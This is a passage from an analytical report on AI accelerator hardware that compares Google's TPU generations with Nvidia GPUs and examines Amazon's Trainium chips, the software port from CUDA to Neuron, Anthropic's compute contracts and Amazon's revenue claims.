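Each input needs one tick per tile, so about 1,350 inputs had to share each tile to keep the array busy. For the most important network in the 2017 paper, Google could batch only 200 inputs, because a user was waiting for the answer. That limited the chip to 200 ÷ 1,350, or about 15% of peak, and it reached 13%. The same problem now limits decode in language models, and Google measured it before anyone had built a large language model.

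Jouppi and colleagues tested the TPU on six neural networks that represented 95% of its work. The networks came from production services including search and translation, and one was part of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. They included MLPs (plain layered networks), LSTMs (which process sequences such as sentences) and CNNs (which mostly process images). The team compared the TPU with two chips that Google had installed in the same period, Intel's Haswell server processor and Nvidia's K80 GPU.

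| Network | Share of the TPU's peak arithmetic | Speed relative to Haswell | Speed relative to K80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 13% | 41 times | 17 times |
| MLP1 | 11% | 19 times | 60 times |
| LSTM0 | 4% | 3.5 times | 8 times |
| LSTM1 | 3% | 1.2 times | 1.0 times |
| CNN0 | 93% | 40 times | 25 times |
| CNN1 | 15% | 71 times | 26 times |

Memory bandwidth limited four of the six neural networks, the MLPs and LSTMs, which made up 90% of the TPU's work. CNN0 came close to the chip's peak speed because a CNN uses the same weights at many positions in an image. According to the team's performance model, four times the memory bandwidth would have made the chip three times as fast on average, while four times the clock rate would have made little difference. With the K80's type of memory and no other changes, the chip would have been two to three times as fast.

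The TPU was still much faster, because even a small share of 92 trillion operations per second was a lot in 2015. Its geometric mean speed was 14.5 times that of Haswell and 13 times that of the K80. When the team weighted the networks by how much Google used them, the averages rose to 29 and 15.

### How the comparison favoured the TPU

The energy results depend on whether the host server's power is counted. For whole servers, the TPU did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as Haswell and 14 to 16 times as much as the K80. Excluding the host server's power raises those figures to 41 to 83 and 25 to 29. Google used the second calculation to justify the project. It is a fair way to decide whether to add a card to a server the company already owns, but the whole-server figures better reflect the electricity bill.

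Several other choices helped the TPU. Haswell did most of its arithmetic in floating point, while the TPU used 8-bit integers. Jouppi and colleagues acknowledge that if every network sped up on Haswell as much as the one they converted to 8-bit integers, the TPU's advantage would drop from 41 to 83 times to 12 to 24 times. They also ran the K80 without its faster "Boost" mode, for reasons of power and cooling, and counted only one of the two dies on each K80 card.

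The response-time limit mattered most. Google's developers wanted 99% of answers from MLP0 within 7 milliseconds. Under that limit, the K80 ran at 37% of its maximum speed and the TPU at 80%. The K80 needed 8.3 milliseconds to reach its maximum. For a buyer who could accept 10 milliseconds, both chips could have run at full speed, and the TPU's lead on this network would have been about 8 times instead of 17. Google's limit was a real requirement, though, and companies design their own chips partly to meet such requirements.

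The designers are credible partly because they publish results unfavorable to their chip. On LSTM1 it was no faster than the GPU, and at a tenth of full load it still used 88% of its full power. However, they omit prices, citing business reasons, and use power as a stand-in for total cost of ownership, so outsiders cannot check whether Google reached its target of a tenfold improvement in cost-performance.

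### Nvidia's answer in 2017

Nvidia objected that the comparison was out of date. By the time Google published its results, the K80 was no longer Nvidia's best chip for the job. Nvidia said that newer chips such as its Tesla P40 could beat the TPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Pits Tesla P40 Inference GPU Against Google’s TPU*. Hexus reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied in a blog post and agreed with Google that practical AI needed accelerators.

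The Next Platform's *Does Google’s TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?* gives the P40 a peak of 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second at 250 watts. The TPU's peak was nearly twice as high, and it was rated at 75 watts. But the TPU seldom came near its peak, so comparing the two peaks reveals little. Google's engineers had expected the objection. They wrote that the P40 was unavailable in early 2015, that they could not know how much of its peak the chip would deliver within their time limits, and that a TPU with better memory would also be much faster. Google kept the first TPU in its own data centres, so Nvidia could not buy one to test.

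Both sides had a point. Comparing chips of the same age makes sense for judging the design, and the P40 was made with a much newer process (16 nanometres against the TPU's 28). But a company deciding whether to keep using a custom chip has to compare it with the chips on sale at the time. By then the TPU had been running for about two years, and Nvidia had replaced the K80.

### TPU v4 against Nvidia's A100

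Google fixed the memory problem in its second TPU, the TPU v2 of 2017, by using HBM, which raised the memory bandwidth from 34 to 700 GB per second. TPU v2 could also train models, and its own links to other TPUs let 256 of them work as one supercomputer, which Google calls a pod. TPU v3 followed in 2018 with liquid cooling and pods of 1,024 chips.

*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) reports the next detailed measurements. On Google's production workloads, each v4 chip was 2.1 times as fast as a v3 chip and did 2.7 times as much work per watt. The paper attributes about 40% of the energy gain to the newer manufacturing process and the rest to design changes. A v4 pod also had four times as many chips as a v3 pod, which made it almost ten times as fast overall.

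Google's engineers compared the TPU with Nvidia's A100 GPU using published results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark for which each vendor chooses the size of the system it enters. Both chips were deployed in 2020 and made with a 7-nanometre process, so the objection about dates was weaker this time. With about 4,000 chips on each side, the TPU trained BERT, an early language model, 1.15 times as fast as the A100 and the image network ResNet 1.67 times as fast. The engineers then measured the power of 64-chip systems, rerunning Nvidia's benchmark code on servers rented from Microsoft. The A100 drew 1.9 times as much power as the TPU on BERT and 1.3 times as much on ResNet. If the speed ratios also held at 64 chips, the TPU did about 2.2 times as much work per watt on both.

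In 2017 the TPU had led the GPU by a factor of about 13. The first paper was about inference and this one is about training, but the lead probably shrank mainly because Nvidia had added matrix circuits of its own. The A100's peak arithmetic speed was 13% higher than the TPU's. One possible reason the designers give for the remaining gap in power is that the A100 has to read its on-chip memory more often, because each number that enters one of its small matrix units is used in only four multiplications, compared with 128 in a TPU v4 array. They say they cannot be certain without more work.

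The comparison leaves out large language models because MLPerf had no benchmark for training them at the time, although they already made up 31% of the training on Google's v4 chips. Google reported that PaLM, its model with 540 billion weights, used 57.8% of the chips' peak arithmetic over 50 days of training. That is good evidence that the pods worked at scale, but we can't infer from it how A100s would have done. The A100 had a clear advantage on paper for producing answers, because it had 80 GB of HBM to the TPU's 32 GB and could read that memory 1.7 times as fast.

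Nvidia announced the A100's successor, the H100, in 2022, a year before the paper appeared. Google's designers left it out because the big cloud companies did not yet offer it at the time of the research. They also wrote that Google publishes this kind of paper only after a chip has run in production, and that the deadline makes its architects stop and compare their work carefully with its rivals'. If Google sold its chips, they wrote, it might have to publish unreviewed white papers much earlier.

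### The optical links

Server failures are a problem when training a large model on thousands of chips. A v4 pod has 1,024 host servers. If each one works 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, a job that needs every server can run only about 36% of the time (0.999 to the power of 1,024). If each works 99.5% of the time, the job can run less than 1% of the time.

Google connected the racks with switches made of tiny mirrors, which tilt to send light from any incoming fibre to any outgoing one. Each rack holds 64 TPUs, connected by copper wires in a 4 by 4 by 4 cube, with 96 optical links leaving the cube's faces. Forty-eight switches connect 64 of these cubes. When a server fails, the switches can connect a different cube, and a job can use any free cubes in the building rather than waiting for neighbouring ones. Google could also start using each rack as soon as it was ready, whereas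 a v3 pod could not be used until workers had installed and tested all 1,024 chips.

The switches let users change the shape of the network to suit a model. In one test, a search program found an arrangement of 512 chips that trained a language model 2.3 times as fast as a novice's arrangement. For GPT-3, the program's arrangement was 1.2 times as fast as an expert's. In both cases the program also changed how the model was divided among the chips, so the gains can't be attributed to the switches alone. The whole optical system made up less than 5% of the pod's price and used less than 3% of its power. Anthropic, or any other chip designer, would get these benefits only if it also designed the network around its chip.

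### How the TPU survived a change of models

Since the first TPU, Google's workload has shifted to Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In 2016 the TPUs mostly ran MLPs, and 29% of their work was on recurrent networks such as LSTMs. By October 2022, recurrent networks had dropped to 2% of training on TPU v4, and Transformers had reached 57%. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports a Transformer share of 74% in 2026.

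The TPUs coped with Transformers because their central circuit multiplies matrices, and Transformers need even more of that than the networks they replaced. The engineers say that building special circuits for recurrent networks would have been wasted effort. Ironwood, the seventh generation, keeps the basic layout of TPU v2, so much of the old software tuning carries over. Luck also played a part, since Google began to design TPU v4 two years before OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3. Google's researchers also had TPUs available when they developed new models, so they presumably favoured models that ran well on them.

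Google did gamble on one kind of model, the recommendation system. Since v2, its training chips have included SparseCores, small processors that look up entries in the huge tables these models use. SparseCores made the models five to seven times as fast on TPU v4. They take up only about 5% of the chip, so Google would have lost little if recommendation systems had become less common.

### Ironwood and the eighth generation

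The table gives the peak figures for the first TPU, the main training chips and the two chips that Google announced in April 2026. It leaves out some cheaper or inference-focused models, such as v5e and the sixth-generation Trillium. One Google paper dates v4 to 2020 and another dates it to 2021.

| TPU | Year | Peak arithmetic per chip (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chips per pod |
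|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 2015 | 92 (8-bit integers) | 34 | – |
| v2 | 2017 | 46 (16-bit) | 700 | 256 |
| v3 | 2018 | 123 (16-bit) | 900 | 1,024 |
| v4 | 2020 | 275 (16-bit) | 1,200 | 4,096 |
| v5p | 2023 | 459 (16-bit) | 2,765 | 8,960 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 (16-bit) or 4,614 (8-bit) | 7,300 | 9,216 |
| 8t | announced 2026 | 12,600 (4-bit) | 6,528 | 9,600 |
| 8i | announced 2026 | 10,100 (4-bit) | 8,601 | up to 1,024 |

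Ironwood is the newest TPU that outside customers can generally use. It has 192 GB of HBM and draws roughly 600 watts, by Patel and Singh's figures. It can also check itself for silent errors, which occur when a slightly faulty chip produces wrong numbers without crashing. The hardware repeats a random sample of calculations when part of the chip would otherwise be idle, and this has caught faulty chips that every other test had missed. A company learns to look for such faults by running very large numbers of chips for years.

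In their 2026 review, Jouppi and colleagues report that pods became 3,600 times as powerful between TPU v2 and Ironwood. That figure compares 16-bit arithmetic on v2 with 8-bit arithmetic on Ironwood. In 16-bit arithmetic the gain is about 1,800 times, because a pod has 36 times as many chips and each chip is 50 times as powerful. The published gain in energy efficiency from v5p to Ironwood, about 5.6 times, also relies on the change of format and falls to 2.8 times in 16-bit arithmetic. Comparing the two formats is fair for a model that works well with 8-bit numbers, but the efficiency figures are peak speed divided by rated power, and they concede that measurements on production workloads would be better. In the v4 paper they had warned readers against judging chips by peak speed, with the A100 as an example.

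Google's claims for the eighth generation call for the same caution. Gupta and Mugazambi say that the 8t offers up to 2.7 times as much training per dollar as Ironwood. The 8t's 4-bit peak is also 2.7 times Ironwood's 8-bit peak. They say that 4-bit numbers double the speed of the chip's matrix units, so at 8 bits the 8t would be only about 1.4 times as fast as Ironwood. The 8t's memory is also slower than Ironwood's. If the training-per-dollar figure assumes 4-bit arithmetic, developers who cannot train with such coarse numbers will gain much less.

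The benefits of co-design are clearer in the 8i. Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that the company designed both chips with its research laboratory, Google DeepMind, and sized the 8i's on-chip memory for the key-value caches of reasoning models. The 8i also has a new network, called Boardfly. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the model, and those parts may sit on distant chips. A message may need 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps to cross the older grid of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, where each row closes into a ring, but at most seven with Boardfly. The 8i replaces the SparseCores with a circuit that combines results from several cores, a frequent step in decode. Google says the 8i delivers up to 80% more inference per dollar than Ironwood.

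On 9 November 2026 Google added two more systems, the 8tx for confidential data and the 8i Max for very long inputs. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* explains that the 8i Max has twice the arithmetic throughput and memory bandwidth of the 8i because it is two chips on one package. Kitson's (2026) *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips to step up competition* reports that both systems should launch in 2027. Google had promised the 8t and 8i for 2026, but in November Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, still listed all four systems as "coming soon".

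The engineers' 2023 remark about white papers has proved accurate. Google now sells TPUs to outsiders, and it announced the eighth generation in blog posts months before the chips were generally available to customers. People outside Google have had little chance to check the claims. Unlike the earlier papers, the posts do not compare the chips with any named rival.

### What Google has gained

By 2022, Google did more than 90% of its model training on TPUs. It trained Gemini 2.5 on several v5p pods of 8,960 chips each, in more than one data centre, and the training made useful progress during 93% of its running time. Google also uses TPUs to serve Gemini to users. Because Google owns the whole system, its programmers can tune a model for a new TPU before the chip is public, while Nvidia's customers mostly have to wait for the release.

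The programme has not made Google independent of other chip companies. Broadcom has worked with it on several generations of TPU, and MediaTek joined as a second design partner for the eighth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*. Google Cloud still rents out machines with Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. The technical papers don't give the TPU programme's total cost or savings, so the best evidence that it pays is indirect, namely that Google has kept funding it for 13 years and other companies have started to buy TPUs.

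Google has rented TPUs to cloud customers since 2018, but SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, writes that Google never fully commercialised them in those years and used them mostly for its own work. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) reports that Google had nearly 100 TPU customers by November 2026, and that some could install the chips in their own data centres. Google says one customer, the trading firm Citadel Securities, runs some workloads two to four times as fast at 30% lower cost, but doesn't name the hardware the firm used before. Google Cloud's total revenue, which includes more than TPUs, rose 103% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Google Adds Two TPU Systems for Sensitive Data and Large AI Workloads* (EconoTimes, 2026).

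Meta is the most prominent possible buyer of TPUs. In November 2025 Tom's Hardware relayed a report that Meta was in talks to rent TPUs in 2026 and buy them the year after. SemiAnalysis had already called Meta a big TPU customer. Talks and analysts' claims are weaker evidence than a contract, and they don't confirm that Meta has bought TPUs.

The report lowered Nvidia's share price and drew a public reply. Nvidia said it was delighted by Google's success and still supplied Google, but was "a generation ahead of the industry" (Fortune, 2025). It also claimed "greater performance, versatility, and fungibility" than custom chips, according to Windows Central. The statement included no measurements. Nvidia's best argument is versatility, because a customer that stops needing its GPUs for one kind of model can easily use them for another or rent them to someone else.

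### Anthropic's lease and Broadcom's loan

Among Google's outside TPU customers, Anthropic has the best-documented contracts. The two companies confirmed a large TPU deal in October 2025 and expanded it with Broadcom in April 2026. Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPU capacity, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story about Anthropic's prospectus.

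Broadcom is a supplier in this arrangement and has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, about a third of the cost of the lease. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains the terms using contracts that Anthropic published with its stock-market filing. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a quarterly fee for the equipment. Instead of paying all of it in cash, Anthropic can give Broadcom notes, which are promises to pay later. Broadcom never hands over any money, so Anthropic can use the loan only for the rent on these chips.

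The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while it is in breach of the agreement. Interest is added to the debt each quarter, so one dollar of rent deferred for five years would grow to about $1.56 at the lower rate and $1.90 at the higher one. The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares. Anthropic does not expect to issue any notes before it goes public.

Anthropic warns investors that Broadcom's two roles create "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect Anthropic's access to computing power. Certain defaults could make much of the lease due at once and limit Anthropic's ability to pay it with the loan. Broadcom also depends on the arrangement, and Reuters expects Anthropic to be its largest compute customer in 2027.

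Anthropic would owe this rent even if its own chip succeeded. If the October rumour about that chip is correct, Broadcom would also be its design partner and would earn money from both the chip and the TPUs.

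## Amazon's Trainium: accounts, contracts and customers' experience

Amazon has described Trainium, its own line of accelerators, mainly in statements to shareholders and announcements of contracts, whereas Google documented its early TPUs with engineering measurements. Much of the other evidence on Trainium comes from customers, who disagree. Anthropic uses more than a million Trainium2 chips, while another AI company complained that Trainium2 was slower than Nvidia's chips.

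### From Annapurna Labs to Trainium3

Amazon acquired its chip team in 2015, when it bought the Israeli start-up Annapurna Labs for roughly $350 million, according to Business Insider's *Inside Amazon's Struggle to Crack Nvidia's AI-Chip Dominance*. Before moving to AI, the team shipped chips for ordinary computing at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud business that rents out Amazon's computers. Its Nitro chips handle networking and security in AWS servers, and its Graviton processors run general software in place of Intel's.

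AWS usually announces new chips at re:Invent, its conference in late November or early December. Customers have usually waited about another year to use them, though the wait was nearly two years for the first Trainium and only about five months for Inferentia2.

| Chip | Announced | Generally available |
|---|---|---|
| Inferentia | November 2018 | December 2019 |
| Trainium | December 2020 | October 2022 |
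| Inferentia2 | November 2022 | April 2023 |
| Trainium2 | November 2023 | December 2024 |
| Trainium3 | December 2024 | December 2025 |
| Trainium3SR | December 2026 | limited preview only |
| Trainium4 | December 2025 | planned for the second half of 2027 |

Amazon designed Inferentia for inference and Trainium for training, but it now uses Trainium for both. The dates in the last column make the programme look slightly further ahead than it is, because a chip can be generally available before Amazon ships it in large quantities. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, wrote in April 2026 that Trainium3 had "just started shipping at the start of 2026", and Anthropic was still waiting for its first large batch.

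### The current chip and server

TSMC makes Trainium3 on a 3-nanometre process. Each chip does about 2.5 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and has 144 GB of HBM, which it can read at 4.9 terabytes per second. That is about 515 operations for each byte read, compared with about 910 for Nvidia's Rubin, also at 8 bits. Trainium3 is much slower than Rubin at both arithmetic and reading memory, but less of its arithmetic hardware would stand idle during decode.

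Amazon compensates for Trainium3's lower speed by connecting more chips. A full Trainium3 server, which Amazon calls an UltraServer, has 144 chips and does about 362 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. Digital Applied (2026) calls this essentially a tie with the 360 quadrillion of Nvidia's Blackwell NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs from the generation before Rubin. Each of those GPUs therefore does about twice as much arithmetic as a Trainium3. Amazon's own switches connect the chips inside the UltraServer, which helps with the traffic between chips in mixture-of-experts models. Annapurna leads Trainium's design, and Marvell and the Taiwanese firm Alchip have been design partners.

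At re:Invent in December 2026, AWS added Trainium3SR, a system that splits the two phases of inference between two kinds of chip. Trainium3 does the prefill, and a new Amazon chip does the decode, keeping its working data in fast on-chip memory (SRAM), much as Groq's design does. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Ergo, Amazon's new open-weight model, runs at 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and peaks at 2,200 on the combined system.

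The size of the model shows how demanding those speeds are. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token, according to Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*. If each weight takes one byte and each pass yields one token, then a single user needs:

55 GB × 400 tokens per second = 22 terabytes per second

55 GB × 2,200 tokens per second = 121 terabytes per second

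The first figure equals the combined memory bandwidth of between four and five Trainium3 chips, and the second equals that of about 25. Speculative decoding would reduce both figures. But peak speed is a poor guide to cost, which depends on how many users can share the system at once. On-chip memory is also small, so a model of this size needs many chips.

Trainium4 should bring a larger jump. Amazon now expects it to have ten times Trainium3's computing performance, five times its memory bandwidth and twice its memory capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026). A year earlier, Amazon was aiming for six times Trainium3's speed on 4-bit numbers and three times on 8-bit numbers. The new tenfold figure is probably for 4-bit numbers too. If so, developers who need 8-bit arithmetic can expect half that gain, or about fivefold.

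### Why early customers stayed with Nvidia

In 2023 Amazon's largest cloud customers hardly used its AI chips. Their use of Trainium was 0.5% of their use of Nvidia's GPUs, and their use of Inferentia was 2.7%, according to an internal Amazon document from April 2024 that Business Insider obtained.

Amazon's staff mostly blamed CUDA, the programming tools that Nvidia launched in 2006 and most AI developers had learned to use. Amazon's equivalent, Neuron, lacked features that customers relied on. Meta, Netflix and others had asked Amazon to support fully sharded data parallel and would not consider Trainium for training without it. This method gives each chip only a slice of the model's weights and fetches the other slices when the chip needs them. Some customers also told Amazon that Inferentia was worse than Nvidia's GPUs in speed and cost.

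AWS did not have enough Nvidia GPUs, and some of its largest customers would not take Amazon's own chips instead. As a result, Amazon delayed services and put millions of dollars of revenue at risk. Amazon's own retail division used Nvidia GPUs to build an image-generation model.

An AWS spokesperson replied that the chips were still new and that Amazon judged them by total use and customer feedback, both "growing well", rather than by their share of workloads. That is partly fair, since AWS had been accumulating GPUs for a decade and any new chip's share would be small by comparison. But it does not explain why customers turned the chips down when they could not get GPUs. The spokesperson also said that Neuron did not necessarily aim to match CUDA, though Amazon's staff had written that they expected only modest adoption until it came closer to doing so.

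Customers still complained after Trainium2 was introduced. Telecomlive's *Amazon “grateful” on customer feedback on its AI chips vs Nvidia’s* summarises a later Business Insider report that Cohere, which develops language models, found both Trainium generations were "underperforming" Nvidia's H100, the main GPU of 2023. Cohere also had very limited access to Trainium2 and frequent service interruptions. Stability AI, an image-generation company, also complained. Amazon said it was grateful for the feedback.

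These complaints don't necessarily contradict Amazon's claim that Trainium2 is better value than a GPU, because a slower chip can still be cheaper per token. *Amazon Undercuts Nvidia With Aggressive AI Chip Discounts* (McLaughlin and Gardizy) reports that AWS offered one longtime customer the computing power of H100s at 25% of the price. A discount that steep suggests Amazon knew customers would want a large incentive to switch.

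### Moving a program from CUDA to Neuron

A short training program shows what they would have to switch. Most developers write such programs in PyTorch, and the core of one for an Nvidia GPU might look like this:

```python
model.to("cuda")
for text, target in data:
    loss = model(text.to("cuda"), target.to("cuda"))
    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()
    optimizer.zero_grad()
    print(loss)
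```

The first line copies the model's weights to the GPU. For each batch of text, the program measures the model's error (the loss), works backward to find how each weight should change, updates the weights, clears the intermediate results and prints the loss. PyTorch runs each line as soon as it reaches it. For each operation, it calls a CUDA routine that Nvidia or someone else has already tuned.

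Until recently, Trainium could not run the program this way. Amazon relied on PyTorch/XLA, an add-on that records operations in a list instead of running them immediately. The programmer replaced "cuda" with a different device and added a marker, `xm.mark_step()`, at the end of each pass through the loop. When the program reached the marker, PyTorch/XLA compiled the whole list into instructions for the chip and ran them.

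This approach can produce fast code, but GPU programmers have to change some habits. Printing the loss before the marker forces the software to stop recording and run what it has, which slows training. A batch with longer texts produces a different list, so the software has to compile again, which is slow for a large model. Programmers avoided this by padding all texts to a few fixed lengths. To train on many chips, they also had to use special XLA versions in place of PyTorch's standard functions for dividing up a model, including the one that Meta and Netflix wanted.

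Amazon has since built TorchNeuron, a new system that runs PyTorch line by line, as a GPU does, and supports the standard functions. In principle, programmers now only have to replace "cuda" with "neuron" (Chen and Patel 2026, *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*).

That works if the program uses only standard operations. Many serious programs also contain kernels handwritten in CUDA, for example to speed up attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. A CUDA kernel divides its work among thousands of small threads. Trainium instead works on whole tiles of a matrix, and the programmer decides when each tile moves from HBM to the on-chip memory and from there to the arithmetic units. The team therefore can't translate a CUDA kernel line by line and has to write and tune a new one in NKI, Amazon's kernel language.

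The team then has to check the results, because two chips can round numbers slightly differently and the small differences may build up over weeks of training. A careful team would train on both chips for a while and compare. Snowflake, a data company and large AWS customer, chose Nvidia's GPUs to train its Arctic model. Its chief executive, Sridhar Ramaswamy, told Business Insider that familiarity with CUDA made it hard to switch, especially when switching might bring unexpected outcomes.

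Whether switching from GPUs to Trainium saves money depends mostly on the customer's size. If the switch costs $1 million in engineers' time and Trainium does 30% more work per dollar, as Amazon claims for Trainium2, the customer saves about 23% on the same work (1 − 1/1.3). A company that spends $500,000 a year on GPUs would need almost nine years to recover the $1 million, by which time the chips would be obsolete, while one that spends $100 million a year would need about 16 days. A large AI developer has far more code to move, but it could also save far more.

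Trainium's software is now much better than it was in 2024. Chen and Patel, of SemiAnalysis, say their engineers tried Trainium3 for a couple of weeks and liked it, but ran into bugs and found the software "nowhere close" to CUDA in maturity. They consider Trainium proven for inference. Training was harder because researchers keep changing their models and need many more functions to work. Amazon has hired the engineer who led Google's effort to run PyTorch directly on TPUs, and its programmers are using AI coding agents to catch up.

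Some smaller customers have started to switch to Trainium. *Amazon's Trainium AI chips gain traction with developers* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reports that one client of Loka, a consultancy, moved its inference to Trainium2 after tests showed savings of up to 35% against the H100. This is modest evidence, because the H100 was already four years old by then. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports a more favourable result from SemiAnalysis's November 2026 benchmark, in which Trainium3 delivered more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300, a GPU system newer than the H100.

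### Anthropic and Project Rainier

Anthropic had more reason than most customers to do this work. Amazon invested about $4 billion in the company starting in 2023, and the deal required Anthropic to use AWS's chips. Amazon later raised its investment to $8 billion.

Project Rainier, which opened in October 2025, is a group of data centres that AWS built with Anthropic and equipped with nearly half a million Trainium2 chips. Amazon says it was the world's largest AI computing cluster at launch, and that Anthropic trains Claude there and serves it to customers. By April 2026 Anthropic was using more than a million Trainium2 chips in total, roughly 70% of the 1.4 million that Amazon said in February it had installed.

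Anthropic's engineers write kernels directly for Trainium instead of relying on Neuron for everything, and they talk with Annapurna's engineers almost every day. Amazon says their discussions range from low-level tuning to architectural decisions for future chips, and that measurements from Claude's training help shape those chips. This co-design gave Anthropic some influence over an accelerator before it had its own chip team, though Amazon makes the final decisions and has other customers to satisfy.

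The arrangement also helps explain why Anthropic and Cohere had such different experiences with Trainium2. Anthropic had a large supply, direct access to the designers and enough work to justify tuning every important routine. Cohere had little access to the chip, and its complaints to Amazon had led to only limited progress.

Chen and Patel say that Anthropic runs inference and reinforcement-learning rollouts on Trainium2 and Trainium3. In a rollout, a model makes many attempts at a task so that the developer can reward the good ones. Rollouts are part of training, but the chip's work in them is mostly decode. Chen and Patel's account is compatible with Amazon's broader statement that Anthropic trains Claude on Trainium, which doesn't specify how much of the training happens on other chips.

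### A contract with an investor

On 20 April 2026 Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years in return for up to 5 GW of capacity, with nearly 1 GW due by the end of 2026. The deal covers Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4, an option on later generations, and tens of millions of Graviton processor cores. The companies have not said how much of the money is for Trainium. Dividing $100 billion by 5 GW does not give the price per gigawatt, because the spending figure is a minimum and the capacity figure is a maximum.

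On the same day, Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets commercial milestones. Amazon is therefore financing a customer that will pay much of the money back. It also gains when Anthropic's value rises. In the third quarter of 2025, it recorded $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic investments (Amazon, 2026). Amazon would have reasons to sign and announce such a contract even if Trainium were mediocre.

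Anthropic's reasons are harder to dismiss. Even if Amazon pays the full $25 billion, Anthropic has to find at least $75 billion elsewhere to meet its minimum commitment. If Trainium produced tokens at a much higher cost than rival chips, Anthropic's margin on every token would suffer. Anthropic also runs Claude on TPUs and GPUs, so it can compare the cost of running the same model on all three, which very few customers can do. It had used Trainium at scale for months when it signed for three generations of the chip.

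But the shortage of AI chips weakens this argument. In April Anthropic admitted that growth in demand had made its service less reliable at peak hours, and it wanted more capacity within three months. A company in that position will rent a second-best chip if it is available soon. The contract is good evidence that Trainium works for large language models when an expert team uses it, at whatever price Anthropic pays, but it is weak evidence that an ordinary customer would do better with Trainium than with a GPU.

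OpenAI is another large customer, but its example doesn't settle the matter because Amazon has invested in it too. GeekWire reports that Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI two months before the Anthropic deal and agreed a $100 billion cloud contract with it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to rent large amounts of Trainium capacity.

### What Amazon's figures measure

Amazon doesn't report Trainium's revenue separately. It most often gives a figure for its whole chip business, which includes Graviton and Nitro. In his April 2026 letter to shareholders, Jassy put this at more than $20 billion a year. That is a run rate, meaning recent revenue from a short period projected over a full year. By December it had passed $25 billion, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. That is about a seventh of AWS's total run rate of $184 billion.

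Analysts disagree about what the figure counts. Digital Applied calls it internal transfer pricing, meaning what AWS would pay Annapurna for the chips. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes it as revenue from the servers that contain them. Jassy's letter supports the second reading, because he says Amazon so far earns money from its chips only through EC2, its server-rental service. In that case, the revenue also pays for memory, buildings and electricity. Every EC2 server also uses Nitro, so Amazon must assign part of each rental to it, but Jassy does not explain how in the letter.

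The growth is also hard to interpret. In February 2026 Amazon reported more than $10 billion for Graviton and Trainium. Two months later the figure was more than $20 billion, but it now included Nitro, which may account for part of the increase. Jassy said the business was growing by triple-digit percentages. At 100% a year, $20 billion in April would become about $32 billion in December. "More than $25 billion" is consistent with that but doesn't confirm it.

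Jassy also estimates that the business would have a run rate of about $50 billion if it sold its chips to AWS and others, as an independent company would. The difference is mostly due to timing. If a chip could be sold for $20,000 or rented out for $6,000 a year over five years, selling it would bring in $20,000 of revenue in the first year, compared with $6,000 from renting it out. When production is rising fast, a company that sells its chips therefore appears much larger than one that rents them out. The $50 billion also depends on the price Amazon assumes for its own chips, which nobody has paid.

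The other main claims, from the letter and from Amazon's earnings call in October 2026, have similar gaps.

| Amazon's claim | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 "largely sold out", Trainium3 "nearly fully-subscribed" (April 2026) | Capacity that customers have reserved | Prices, the number of customers, and whether they would have preferred GPUs |
| Trainium2 has about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs | Work done per dollar | The GPU, the models, and the prices used |
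| Trainium3 is 30–40% better than Trainium2 | Progress between Amazon's own chips | Nvidia's progress in the same period |
| Trainium will save "tens of billions" of capital spending a year | A forecast for Amazon's costs "at scale" | The date, and the price of the GPUs it would replace |
| Customers saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | An estimate against other chips | Trainium's share, since it includes Graviton |
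| Revenue commitments rose more than 20-fold in a year | Signed contracts | The starting amount, and Graviton's share |

*现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, 鲍's Chinese account of the October call, reports the last two claims. A few very large contracts could produce a 20-fold rise, and Anthropic and OpenAI each signed one that year.

The price-performance claim needs the most care because Amazon sets the rental price of both kinds of chip, so it can improve Trainium's price-performance by cutting Trainium's price without changing the hardware. Jassy had claimed a larger advantage in his 2025 letter, which said Trainium2's price-performance was 30–40% better than that of the GPU servers then available. What each chip costs to build and run would be a better measure of Amazon's own costs. Amazon doesn't publish those figures, though Jassy expects Trainium to add several percentage points to operating margins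 on inference, compared with using other companies' chips.

Amazon can get much of that benefit without persuading anyone to switch. Bedrock, its service for running AI models, does most of its inference on Trainium. Bedrock's customers pay for a model's output and Amazon chooses the hardware, so they never have to work with Neuron. Amazon says that more than 100,000 customers use Trainium, and that count probably includes many Bedrock customers. Their use shows that Trainium can serve models reliably, but not that they prefer it.

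### Selling chips outside AWS

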